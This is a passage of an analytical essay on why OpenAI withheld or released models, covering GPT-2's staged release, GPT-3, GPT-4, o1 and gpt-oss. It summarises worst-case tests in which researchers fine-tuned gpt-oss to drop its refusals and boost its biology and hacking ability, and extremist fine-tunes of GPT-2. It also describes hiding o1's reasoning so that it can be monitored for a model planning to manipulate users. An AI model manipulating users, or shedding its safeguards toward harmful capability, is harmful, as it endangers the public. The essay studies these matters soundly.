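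The courts did not have to decide how these motives affected secrecy. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that a judge ruled in January 2026 that the notes could be read as supporting Musk's fraud claim. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Brockman's notes are about OpenAI's legal form and relate to its secrecy only indirectly, because a company's owners usually gain when it has something its competitors can't copy.

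### Competition and the Charter

The most direct competitive argument against openness in these emails came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla. He wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018 that companies could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, and that Google could then run it on far more hardware. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but went on publishing, he warned, "you might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google for free. The next day Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right".

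Karpathy wasn't a neutral adviser, since he was recommending that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his employer. But his argument was only partly commercial. He was worried about strengthening Google, and his phrase "making things worse" suggests harm to the world as well as to OpenAI's prospects. Sutskever and Brockman had received this argument for secrecy as a way to keep a lead by February 2018, though the published emails contain no reply to it.

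Brockman had written to Musk on the night of 31 January with his own plan. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and said the organization should try its best to remain a nonprofit. He also wanted more work on safety because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". OpenAI should "be perceived" as a place that did good for the research community, he wrote, and should keep other laboratories open by example. But he also said, "We don't encourage paper writing." He was probably excusing OpenAI's modest showing in a chart of conference papers, not describing a policy of secrecy, but the remark is hard to reconcile with leading by example.

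The email is some evidence of a sincere safety motive, but Brockman was trying to keep a donor, and his fundraising messages weren't always accurate. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that he admitted he never made a $100,000 donation he had mentioned in an email asking others to give.

Two months later, on 2 April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". In the published version, OpenAI said that it currently released most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This public prediction follows Sutskever's 2016 timetable but omits his point about recruitment and Karpathy's about competition.

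The promise about safety research offers a way to check OpenAI's later behaviour, since a company that closed for the reasons in the Charter should have kept publishing its safety findings. The Charter is much vaguer about when OpenAI would start publishing less. OpenAI gave an example of when it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, namely when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it gave no such example for publishing less. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five newer principles for the company, none of which covers publishing research.

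OpenAI was planning the capped-profit company before it released the Charter. On 25 March 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him that Altman was considering a way for four or five large corporations to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their stake. She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". OpenAI was already courting investors who wanted access to its technology when it predicted in the Charter that it would publish less.

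In late April, Zilis reported that rapid progress on a system for playing the video game *Dota 2* was making some OpenAI staff fear that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. This alarm and the search for investors appear in the emails within weeks of each other, too close together for their order to show which mattered more.

There is less written evidence after that. In an update to Musk on 17 December 2018, which OpenAI published, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". The documents OpenAI selected for publication include none from between late December and March 2019, a period that covers the weeks in which it announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model.

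## GPT-2: a safety claim that can be checked against what happened

There are few private messages from early 2019, but OpenAI discussed GPT-2 at length in public. Of all OpenAI's decisions to withhold something, the decision to withhold GPT-2 comes closest to an experiment, because OpenAI named the harms it feared at the time, tested for some of them over the next nine months, and then released the model in full.

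OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue it for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. On topics common in that text, such as Brexit, about half of its outputs were reasonable.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the larger versions' weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

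These dangers are much more ordinary than the one in Sutskever's 2016 email, which was that an unscrupulous developer might build unsafe AI during a hard takeoff. OpenAI linked the two by quoting its Charter's prediction that it would publish less and saying GPT-2 might be an early case. But even if OpenAI was right about spam, that would be little evidence that it was right about a takeoff.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
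|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of all four versions' writing and part of the training dataset |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI's timeline lists only part of the dataset as released. Fear of misuse can't explain withholding the rest after November, because by then anyone could download the finished model. OpenAI may have withheld it because of copyright or the trouble of republishing millions of other people's web pages.

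Before the full release, OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the larger versions. The standard agreement banned commercial use and required partners to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them, but OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. A laboratory concerned about safety would be expected to give access only to vetted researchers. The ban on commercial use would also have suited a company that hoped to sell the model later.

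### What the tests found

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues collected the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Nine of the 15 authors worked at OpenAI and were assessing their own employer's decision, but outside partners ran some of the most important tests.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. They had the model continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found stories by the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, and those by the two larger versions about 75% of the time. In its August post, OpenAI cited one group of readers in which 72% found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found the real ones credible.

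Someone running a large spam operation wouldn't want to pick the best attempts by hand, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without that step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on scales of 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 10.

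The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. The full model did produce more of the most convincing stories, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million version. No reader commented that a machine might have written the story, though one noticed that it seemed to describe two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

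The study covered one news event and measured whether people believed a story, but not whether the story would spread or change anyone's behaviour. Still, OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is risky as a general policy, because a company that always compares its next model with its last release can reach almost any level of danger in steps that each look small.

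OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector, which OpenAI built on a language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% accuracy for the largest. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

The bar is so high because most text online is genuine. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and the detector was right about 95% of the fake posts and 95% of the genuine ones. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine posts, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be genuine.

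The most worrying results came from the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. Its researchers made white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist versions of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller collection of texts). They had each version continue the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". To check whether the resulting passages were ideologically consistent, they compared each version's most distinctive words and had software sort the passages by topic. The passages mostly fell into clear ideological groups.

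There were some lapses, such as when the white supremacist version for a few lines called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because its training texts included the terrorist Anders Breivik's manifesto, which recites arguments against Christianity to rebut them. Fine-tuning made the text much harder for an existing detector, Grover, to recognise, though the researchers tested only a small sample.

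Specialists showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. This supports withholding the weights in particular, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model without its maker knowing. But the result didn't show that extremists would do the same, or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some people discussing misuse of GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no misuse and no sign of anyone writing the necessary code. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement, and that interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously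 thought".

This was weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. OpenAI couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the period, so any lack of misuse may have been due to OpenAI withholding the full model.

OpenAI's release decisions did not clearly follow from the test results. In August it said that the credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. It also said that a partner's findings could change its plan for the full model, but it released that model in November, after Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2. OpenAI seems to have given more weight to the lack of observed misuse and to what other developers were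 doing.

### What outsiders could copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600–800, plus processors that Google let him use for free. He had never worked with this kind of model before. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

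His copy may not have been as good as he first thought. In an *Addendum*, he admitted to beginner's mistakes in evaluating it, such as letting test material mix with the training data.

In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went further and published the weights of their own 1.5-billion version. They had no experience with language models either. Google again provided the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They found that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that many other people could replicate GPT-2 too, and that large models were useful for detecting machine-written text. Earlier that month, OpenAI had written that nobody had yet released a model of that size. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated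 GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights.

Withholding the full model therefore kept the public from getting a comparable one for about six months. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the implications. The value of this delay depends on what people could do with it. A software maker can use such a delay to fix a flaw, but a software fix can't stop readers from believing fake news. OpenAI and others did use the time to build detectors, though none was accurate enough to use alone.

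The delay also did not stop anyone with $50,000 and enough time from training a copy. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that their approach would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills and resources, and that "security through obscurity" was no longer a workable strategy for GPT-2. The person Sutskever had feared in 2016, with overwhelming amounts of hardware, could have trained a copy easily.

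Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and co-wrote the announcement, later suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong (*Import AI 375*, Clark 2024). By his figures, training such a model cost $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024. If those figures are right, no developer could have kept GPT-2's abilities scarce for long.

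### Futility, hype and practice

Many researchers had objected from the start. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Critics also complained that outsiders couldn't fully verify OpenAI's results without the model.

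The replications largely support the charge that withholding the model was futile, at least from August onwards. But people can sincerely take a precaution that turns out to be useless, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

The charge of hype is about OpenAI's motive, and the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI certainly wanted attention. The Next Web reported that OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they held their stories until a set time, which is why so many alarming articles appeared on 14 February. The Next Web also considered this a fairly normal way to make an announcement. Both a company seeking publicity and a laboratory seeking a public debate about what researchers should publish would brief journalists.

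OpenAI said it wanted such a debate. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing potentially dangerous work, as biologists and security researchers already had. On this view, GPT-2 didn't have to be very dangerous, because the decision was practice for a more dangerous model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision partly on similar grounds, arguing that developers would have to consider misuse if progress in AI was to be sustainable.

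Whittlestone and Ovadya traced this part of the dispute to a disagreement about how soon much more harmful systems would arrive. The sooner they arrive, the more there is to gain from developing procedures early, even if current models don't need them. OpenAI's leaders expected rapid progress, so they had more reason than most of their critics to think practicing these procedures was worthwhile.

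OpenAI had already made this argument in the original announcement, so it didn't invent the defence after the feared harm failed to appear. Clark and Miles Brundage, two of the announcement's seven authors, had also worked on the 2018 report about malicious uses of AI, which raised the idea of withholding some findings a year before OpenAI tried it with GPT-2.

Almost nothing could count against this defence. If people had misused GPT-2, OpenAI's caution would have looked justified, and if they hadn't, it could still be described as good practice. OpenAI had also said it was withholding the model because of concern about malicious uses, so readers could reasonably have thought it was warning them about GPT-2 itself.

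The practice had some influence. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their Grover model in stages, and Salesforce published an analysis of social effects alongside its own language model. Some people were still recommending staged release four years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

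By November 2019, OpenAI's main remaining reason for delaying the full GPT-2 model was probably to practice staged release. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

### What the full release says about motive

A laboratory that sincerely feared misuse could reasonably have released the full GPT-2 model in November. OpenAI's researchers had found no strong evidence of misuse, the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of a model already public, and comparable models were available. OpenAI had withheld the full model while it studied the risks, as it had said it would.

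A company that cared only about money might also have released GPT-2. The model had some practical uses, and a former OpenAI intern had already built a code-completion tool on it. But OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, and it could hardly charge much for something that two students were giving away. It had little to lose by releasing the model and might win back some of the researchers it had annoyed in February. The release also fits the motive of keeping a lead, because by then OpenAI had no lead in model size.

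Clark recalled that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, they were already thinking of the stronger models they could get just by making it bigger. The paper OpenAI published in February showed performance improving as the model grew from about 120 million weights to 1.5 billion. This finding was probably more valuable to a rival laboratory than the weights, since the rival could afford to train a similar model itself. A spammer would have had much more use for the finished model than for the finding. OpenAI published the finding and withheld the weights, which makes more sense as a precaution against misuse than as an attempt to slow down rivals.

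This is only moderate evidence for the safety motive. OpenAI also withheld its training code and dataset, which would have saved a competitor some work. Publishing the paper helped it attract researchers. A laboratory that mainly wanted publicity might also have described an impressive model and refused to release it, and OpenAI had reasons to want publicity, since less than a month later it announced the capped-profit company it had been planning for some time.

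### Being wrong and being insincere

Clark concluded that every misuse OpenAI listed in 2019 eventually happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. He also thought the effects had been less serious than he and his colleagues expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024 was probably producing low-quality text to make money, which they had not foreseen. He regretted that OpenAI had made strong claims without enough experiments to support them. For example, it had compared fake news with real news but had not tested whether GPT-2 could help someone impersonate another person.

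OpenAI was therefore wrong about how soon the harm would come and probably about how bad it would be. This is a good reason to doubt its judgement but only weak evidence that it was dishonest, because people who sincerely fear a new technology often misjudge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sincere warnings of this kind turn out to be wrong 70% of the time and insincere ones 90% of the time. If we started with a 50% probability that OpenAI was sincere, learning that its warning was wrong would lower that only to about 44%. An accurate warning would not have proved much either, since a company looking for an excuse has reason to choose a plausible danger.

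Better evidence of insincerity would be a private message in which someone called the danger a pretext, or test results that OpenAI hid because they were reassuring. Nobody says anything like that about GPT-2 in the published messages. OpenAI also published reassuring results that made its original warning look overstated, including the finding that would-be misusers had little technical skill.

Clark's account is further evidence of sincerity, though he isn't a neutral witness. By 2024 he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and had little reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. But he had his own reputation to consider, and having been naive is less embarrassing than having been dishonest. He is also a better witness to the thinking of the people who wrote the announcement than to the thinking of the executives preparing to raise money, who may have approved the decision for other reasons.

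## The reasons OpenAI gave in public from GPT-3 onward

OpenAI had justified withholding GPT-2 mainly by citing the harm people might do with it. Seven months after releasing that model in full, it kept the weights of GPT-3 private and gave several reasons, the first of which was money. The combination of reasons it gives has changed with almost every decision since.

| Date | Decision | Safety reasons | Money or rivals | Other reasons |
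|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Offer GPT-3 through an API and keep the weights | Easier to respond to misuse | Revenue to pay for research | Few people could run so large a model |
| March 2023 | Withhold GPT-4's size, data and methods | "Safety implications" | "Competitive landscape" | None |
| September 2024 | Hide the reasoning of the model o1 | Monitoring the model; not showing users unaligned reasoning | "Competitive advantage" | User experience |
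| August 2025 | Release the gpt-oss weights | Tests found little added risk | None | Wider access and new research |
| October 2026 | Publish mathematics but not the model that wrote it | Still working to release it "responsibly" | None | None |

### GPT-3: revenue, size and control

In its June 2020 announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have benefited from them directly, while an API would make them accessible to small businesses. Finally, an API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

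The point about size is a poor reason to withhold the weights, since OpenAI could have released them and still offered an API for those who couldn't run the model. It also weakens the point about misuse, because if only larger companies could run GPT-3, few spammers could have run it, at least until computing became cheaper. The organisations best placed to use the weights in 2020 were OpenAI's competitors, though OpenAI didn't mention competition. When OpenAI described its motives to a US government agency in 2024, it quoted its old reasons about revenue and misuse but left out the one about size.

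OpenAI used the control the API gave it. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and the reviewers asked who would use it and how freely they could generate text. OpenAI considered an application especially risky if it let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt. It banned spam, harassment, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Rules like these turn away paying customers, so they are some evidence of a safety motive, although a company also has commercial reasons to avoid a scandal over its first product.

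Researchers had a harder time getting access. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme but at first admitted "a very limited number".

OpenAI listed revenue first in its 2020 explanation, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to hide a commercial motive. But it said the revenue would pay for its mission, and readers in 2020 had no way to check whether revenue would become a goal in itself.

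### GPT-4 and the Sutskever interview

By March 2023 OpenAI was citing competition instead of revenue. The GPT-4 report gave competition and safety as joint reasons for a list of omissions, without explaining which reason applied to which item. For some items the safety reason is hard to see. Knowing how many weights GPT-4 has would not help anyone commit fraud. It would help another laboratory estimate the cost of building a similar model, so publishing the number is dangerous only if the danger comes from other laboratories, and in that case the safety motive is the same as the motive to keep a lead.

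OpenAI kept sharing safety information, as it had promised in its Charter. It attached a long account of the model's risks to its GPT-4 report and published software for testing models. It also planned to share more technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever explained the decision more frankly the day after the launch. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, The Verge's James Vincent reported that Sutskever called both reasons "self evident" and then ranked them. "It's competitive out there," Sutskever said, adding that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He saw the secrecy as a sign that the field was maturing.

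He said safety was not yet as salient a reason but would become one, because the models were getting more powerful and at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with them. He expected that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

Vincent also asked whether fear of lawsuits was one reason for hiding the training data. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. Most lawyers would have told him not to answer that question, so his silence is poor evidence of piracy, but a legal motive remains possible.

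Sutskever probably believed his ranking, because it was awkward for OpenAI. A nonprofit with a mission to benefit everyone still controlled the company, and Musk had accused it only weeks earlier of maximising profit. Saying that GPT-4 was too dangerous to describe would have been more convenient. People seldom say things that damage their own side unless they believe them, which is why courts sometimes accept a statement against the speaker's interest from a witness they can't question.

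His answer counts against the idea that safety was the main reason. It also counts against the charge that OpenAI was using safety as cover, since a company with a cover story has little reason to undermine it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three accounts start out equally likely:

| Account of the GPT-4 decision | Chance that Sutskever ranks competition first | Probability before | Probability after |
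|---|---|---|---|
| Safety was the main reason | 5% | 33% | 8% |
| Competition was the main reason, and OpenAI was open about it | 50% | 33% | 77% |
| Competition was the main reason, and OpenAI used safety to hide it | 10% | 33% | 15% |

The answer partly served OpenAI's interest, so the real effect is probably smaller. It is good advertising to say that many companies want to build your product and that it is very hard to build. Customers are also reassured to hear that the product isn't very dangerous yet. His forecast about safety deserves less weight than his admission about competition, because the forecast gave OpenAI a reason to stay closed for as long as its models kept improving.

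Sutskever gave almost the same answer at Stanford a few weeks later. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked him whether safety had driven the change or whether it was "a devil's compact" to get cash from Microsoft and others. He replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision, and that AI was "in the competitive phase". He neither confirmed nor denied the part about Microsoft, although he had just said there were obviously "near-term commercial incentives" against open source.

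A second statement from Sutskever adds little weight, but it is more precise and comes close to settling the but-for test. If safety alone would not have been enough to keep GPT-4 closed, then by his account competition made the difference. He was speaking for himself, though, and other executives may have ranked the reasons differently.

At Stanford he also described a model that would be too powerful to publish, one that could set up a biological research laboratory on its own by doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring technicians and running the experiments. He thought open-sourcing was "a great thing" below some level of capability and "obviously irresponsible" above it, but conceded that people could argue about where that level was. He had been just as vague in 2016 about when OpenAI should become less open.

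That 2016 email also makes it harder to interpret his remark to The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research. He said that open-sourcing AGI made no sense because it would be extremely powerful. But he had given Musk much the same argument within a month of OpenAI's launch, when he still thought sharing everything was right for the time being. The remark therefore doesn't show that he had recently come to expect more dangerous AI. He may have meant that the founders' public promise was a mistake, or that they should have stopped sharing research sooner. By 2023, OpenAI also had a commercial reason for secrecy, because many companies wanted to copy its technology.

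Several outsiders argued that the secrecy was itself a safety problem. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people couldn't judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data it was trained on. He compared the model to a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

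### o1 and its hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead.

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company gave a safety argument for doing so:

1. OpenAI may want to read the chain of thought for warning signs, such as a model planning to manipulate its user.
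2. This works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI must not train it to make its reasoning polite or acceptable.
3. Reasoning without that training may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users to see.
4. OpenAI therefore hides it.

The case for hiding the reasoning from users depends on the third step, because the first two concern only what OpenAI reads and how it trains the model. OpenAI could have dealt with that third problem in other ways, for example by showing software developers the reasoning with a warning. "Competitive advantage", which OpenAI listed alongside user experience and monitoring, explains the secrecy more directly, because a rival that collected thousands of these chains of reasoning could train its own model to imitate them.

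OpenAI also billed developers for the reasoning it hid from them, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision to hide the reasoning had disadvantages.

Eleven months later OpenAI released gpt-oss with its full chain of thought visible, so it evidently didn't think raw reasoning was always too harmful to show. By then rivals could get raw reasoning from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, so hiding it gave OpenAI less protection from them. The comparison isn't exact, because gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best model and OpenAI couldn't have monitored people running it on their own machines.

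### Altman before and after DeepSeek

Altman answered questions about open source on Reddit in October 2024 and on 31 January 2025. In October he defended closed models by saying that they made it easier for OpenAI to hit the safety threshold it wanted. That is a modest claim, since it doesn't rule out an open model meeting the threshold.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 between the two sessions. Tangermann wrote in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source* that DeepSeek had embarrassed OpenAI by showing that others could recreate its chatbots at a tiny fraction of the cost, and that technology shares had lost $1 trillion.

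In January a user asked Altman whether he would consider publishing some of OpenAI's research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he was in favour and conceded in the same answer that the company had been on the wrong side of history. In the longer quotation in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), he said he thought OpenAI needed a different open source strategy, but added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was "not our current highest priority".

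This apparent admission against interest hurt him less than Sutskever's had hurt OpenAI, because after DeepSeek's success many of the people he was addressing already agreed with him, and he didn't commit OpenAI to anything. The change in his position since October is more informative. He had gone from defending closed models on safety grounds to regretting them, without claiming that open models had become safer in the meantime. OpenAI's lead, however, had plainly shrunk.

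By April OpenAI was planning an open model. Rao, a critic quoted in Fortune, thought the company was "talking out of both sides" by warning that open models were dangerous while courting the developers who used them. Fortune also pointed out that OpenAI couldn't release an open model that competed with its own paid ones. The introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, however, raises the question of whether the turn away from openness had been unnecessary, and perhaps even bad for business.

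### Training gpt-oss to do harm

When OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, Altman said he wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" and hoped it would enable new research, Fortune (2025) reported. Given what OpenAI had said about GPT-3, it also had to explain why gpt-oss was safe enough to release as an open model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two tests for the larger model. OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both questions.

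The evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all of whom worked at OpenAI. Other developers had mostly tested whether the model they released would refuse dangerous requests. That reveals little about an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues therefore did what they thought a capable attacker would do, assuming one with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

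OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. It learned to search the web while reasoning, and it practised on expert questions and on laboratory protocols with mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model. They trained a second version on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the model must break into software and find a hidden string of text.

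The biology version improved substantially and became very good at answering written questions, but it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI sold only through its own servers and had rated below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of their four biology tests and lost on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

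The hacking version barely improved. On a set of simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because they didn't give the rival models the same harmful training and so underestimated what those models could do. But their training sets were also fairly small and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also reported that cutting some of the biology data by about half before training had made no substantial difference, a finding that is more credible because it does nothing to advertise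 OpenAI's precautions.

This was a much better test than anything OpenAI did before withholding GPT-2. But much of the argument for release rested on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about GPT-2's larger versions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this approach, that small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous one.

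### Lower risk or more competition?

GPT-oss was far more capable than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had withheld five years earlier partly because of misuse, so the absolute danger of releasing a model had not fallen by 2025. Only the marginal risk had fallen, because competitors were giving away strong models. DeepSeek's releases therefore made it less dangerous for OpenAI to publish an open model, and they also made having one more useful.

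The timing favours competition as the explanation for OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight model. If low marginal risk had been enough, OpenAI could have published GPT-3's weights in 2023, after Meta's roughly comparable LLaMA leaked online. It published no open-weight language model for more than two years after the leak, although its leaders had privately considered one in 2022. Altman called for a new strategy within weeks of DeepSeek's success, months before the safety tests appeared. The tests therefore can't explain why OpenAI wanted the release, though they could have stopped it.

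OpenAI's choice of what to release is weaker evidence of its motives, because a company would keep its most capable system private whether it was following a danger threshold or protecting its best product. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper paid models, but was generally weaker than o3. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and it did not release that system's weights.

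OpenAI most likely released an open model because competition gave it a reason to and the test results allowed it. Both may have been necessary. The altered model did not reach the High threshold, so nobody knows whether OpenAI would have published gpt-oss if it had, but there is no sign that the company would have.

The release also went against Sutskever's forecast that everyone would soon see open-sourcing as unwise. Two and a half years later, OpenAI was promoting an open model. He might reply that gpt-oss was still less capable than the models he had in mind.

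### The mathematics model of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it had begun training another model on 28 August 2026. By 8 September it had used the model to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results.

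OpenAI shared a good deal about its maths work but kept the model private. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt. Many of the proofs have versions that a computer can check. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

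OpenAI gave hardly any reason for this. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was "working to responsibly release the model". The word "responsibly" suggests a concern about safety, but OpenAI named no danger, test or date. In September it had explained slightly more, saying that mathematical discoveries can have a wide range of applications, which made responsible deployment important. It mentioned neither competition nor revenue in October.

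The delay may have been ordinary. Training had begun less than six weeks earlier, and a careful company would need time to test a new model whatever its motives. If three hours of an existing service is a fair comparison, the cost of running the model doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, at least for typical problems. A company could also benefit commercially from publishing spectacular results from a product that nobody else could use yet. OpenAI's statement is too brief to distinguish between these explanations, but its reasons for withholding GPT-3 were specific enough for outsiders to examine.

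Mathematicians on an independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted about the release objected to the arrangement. They had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and Constantin quotes their warning about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians also doubted whether they could build on the findings without access to the model. OpenAI replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools for scientists faster. That is a reason to test a model privately before release, but it doesn't explain how long the model should stay private.

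## The capped-profit company and the Microsoft contracts

In June 2020, OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3. By then, it had investors who hoped for a return and a partner with a licence to its technology. The terms of these deals help show who stood to lose money if OpenAI published a model, whatever its leaders told interviewers about their motives.

### What donations could not buy

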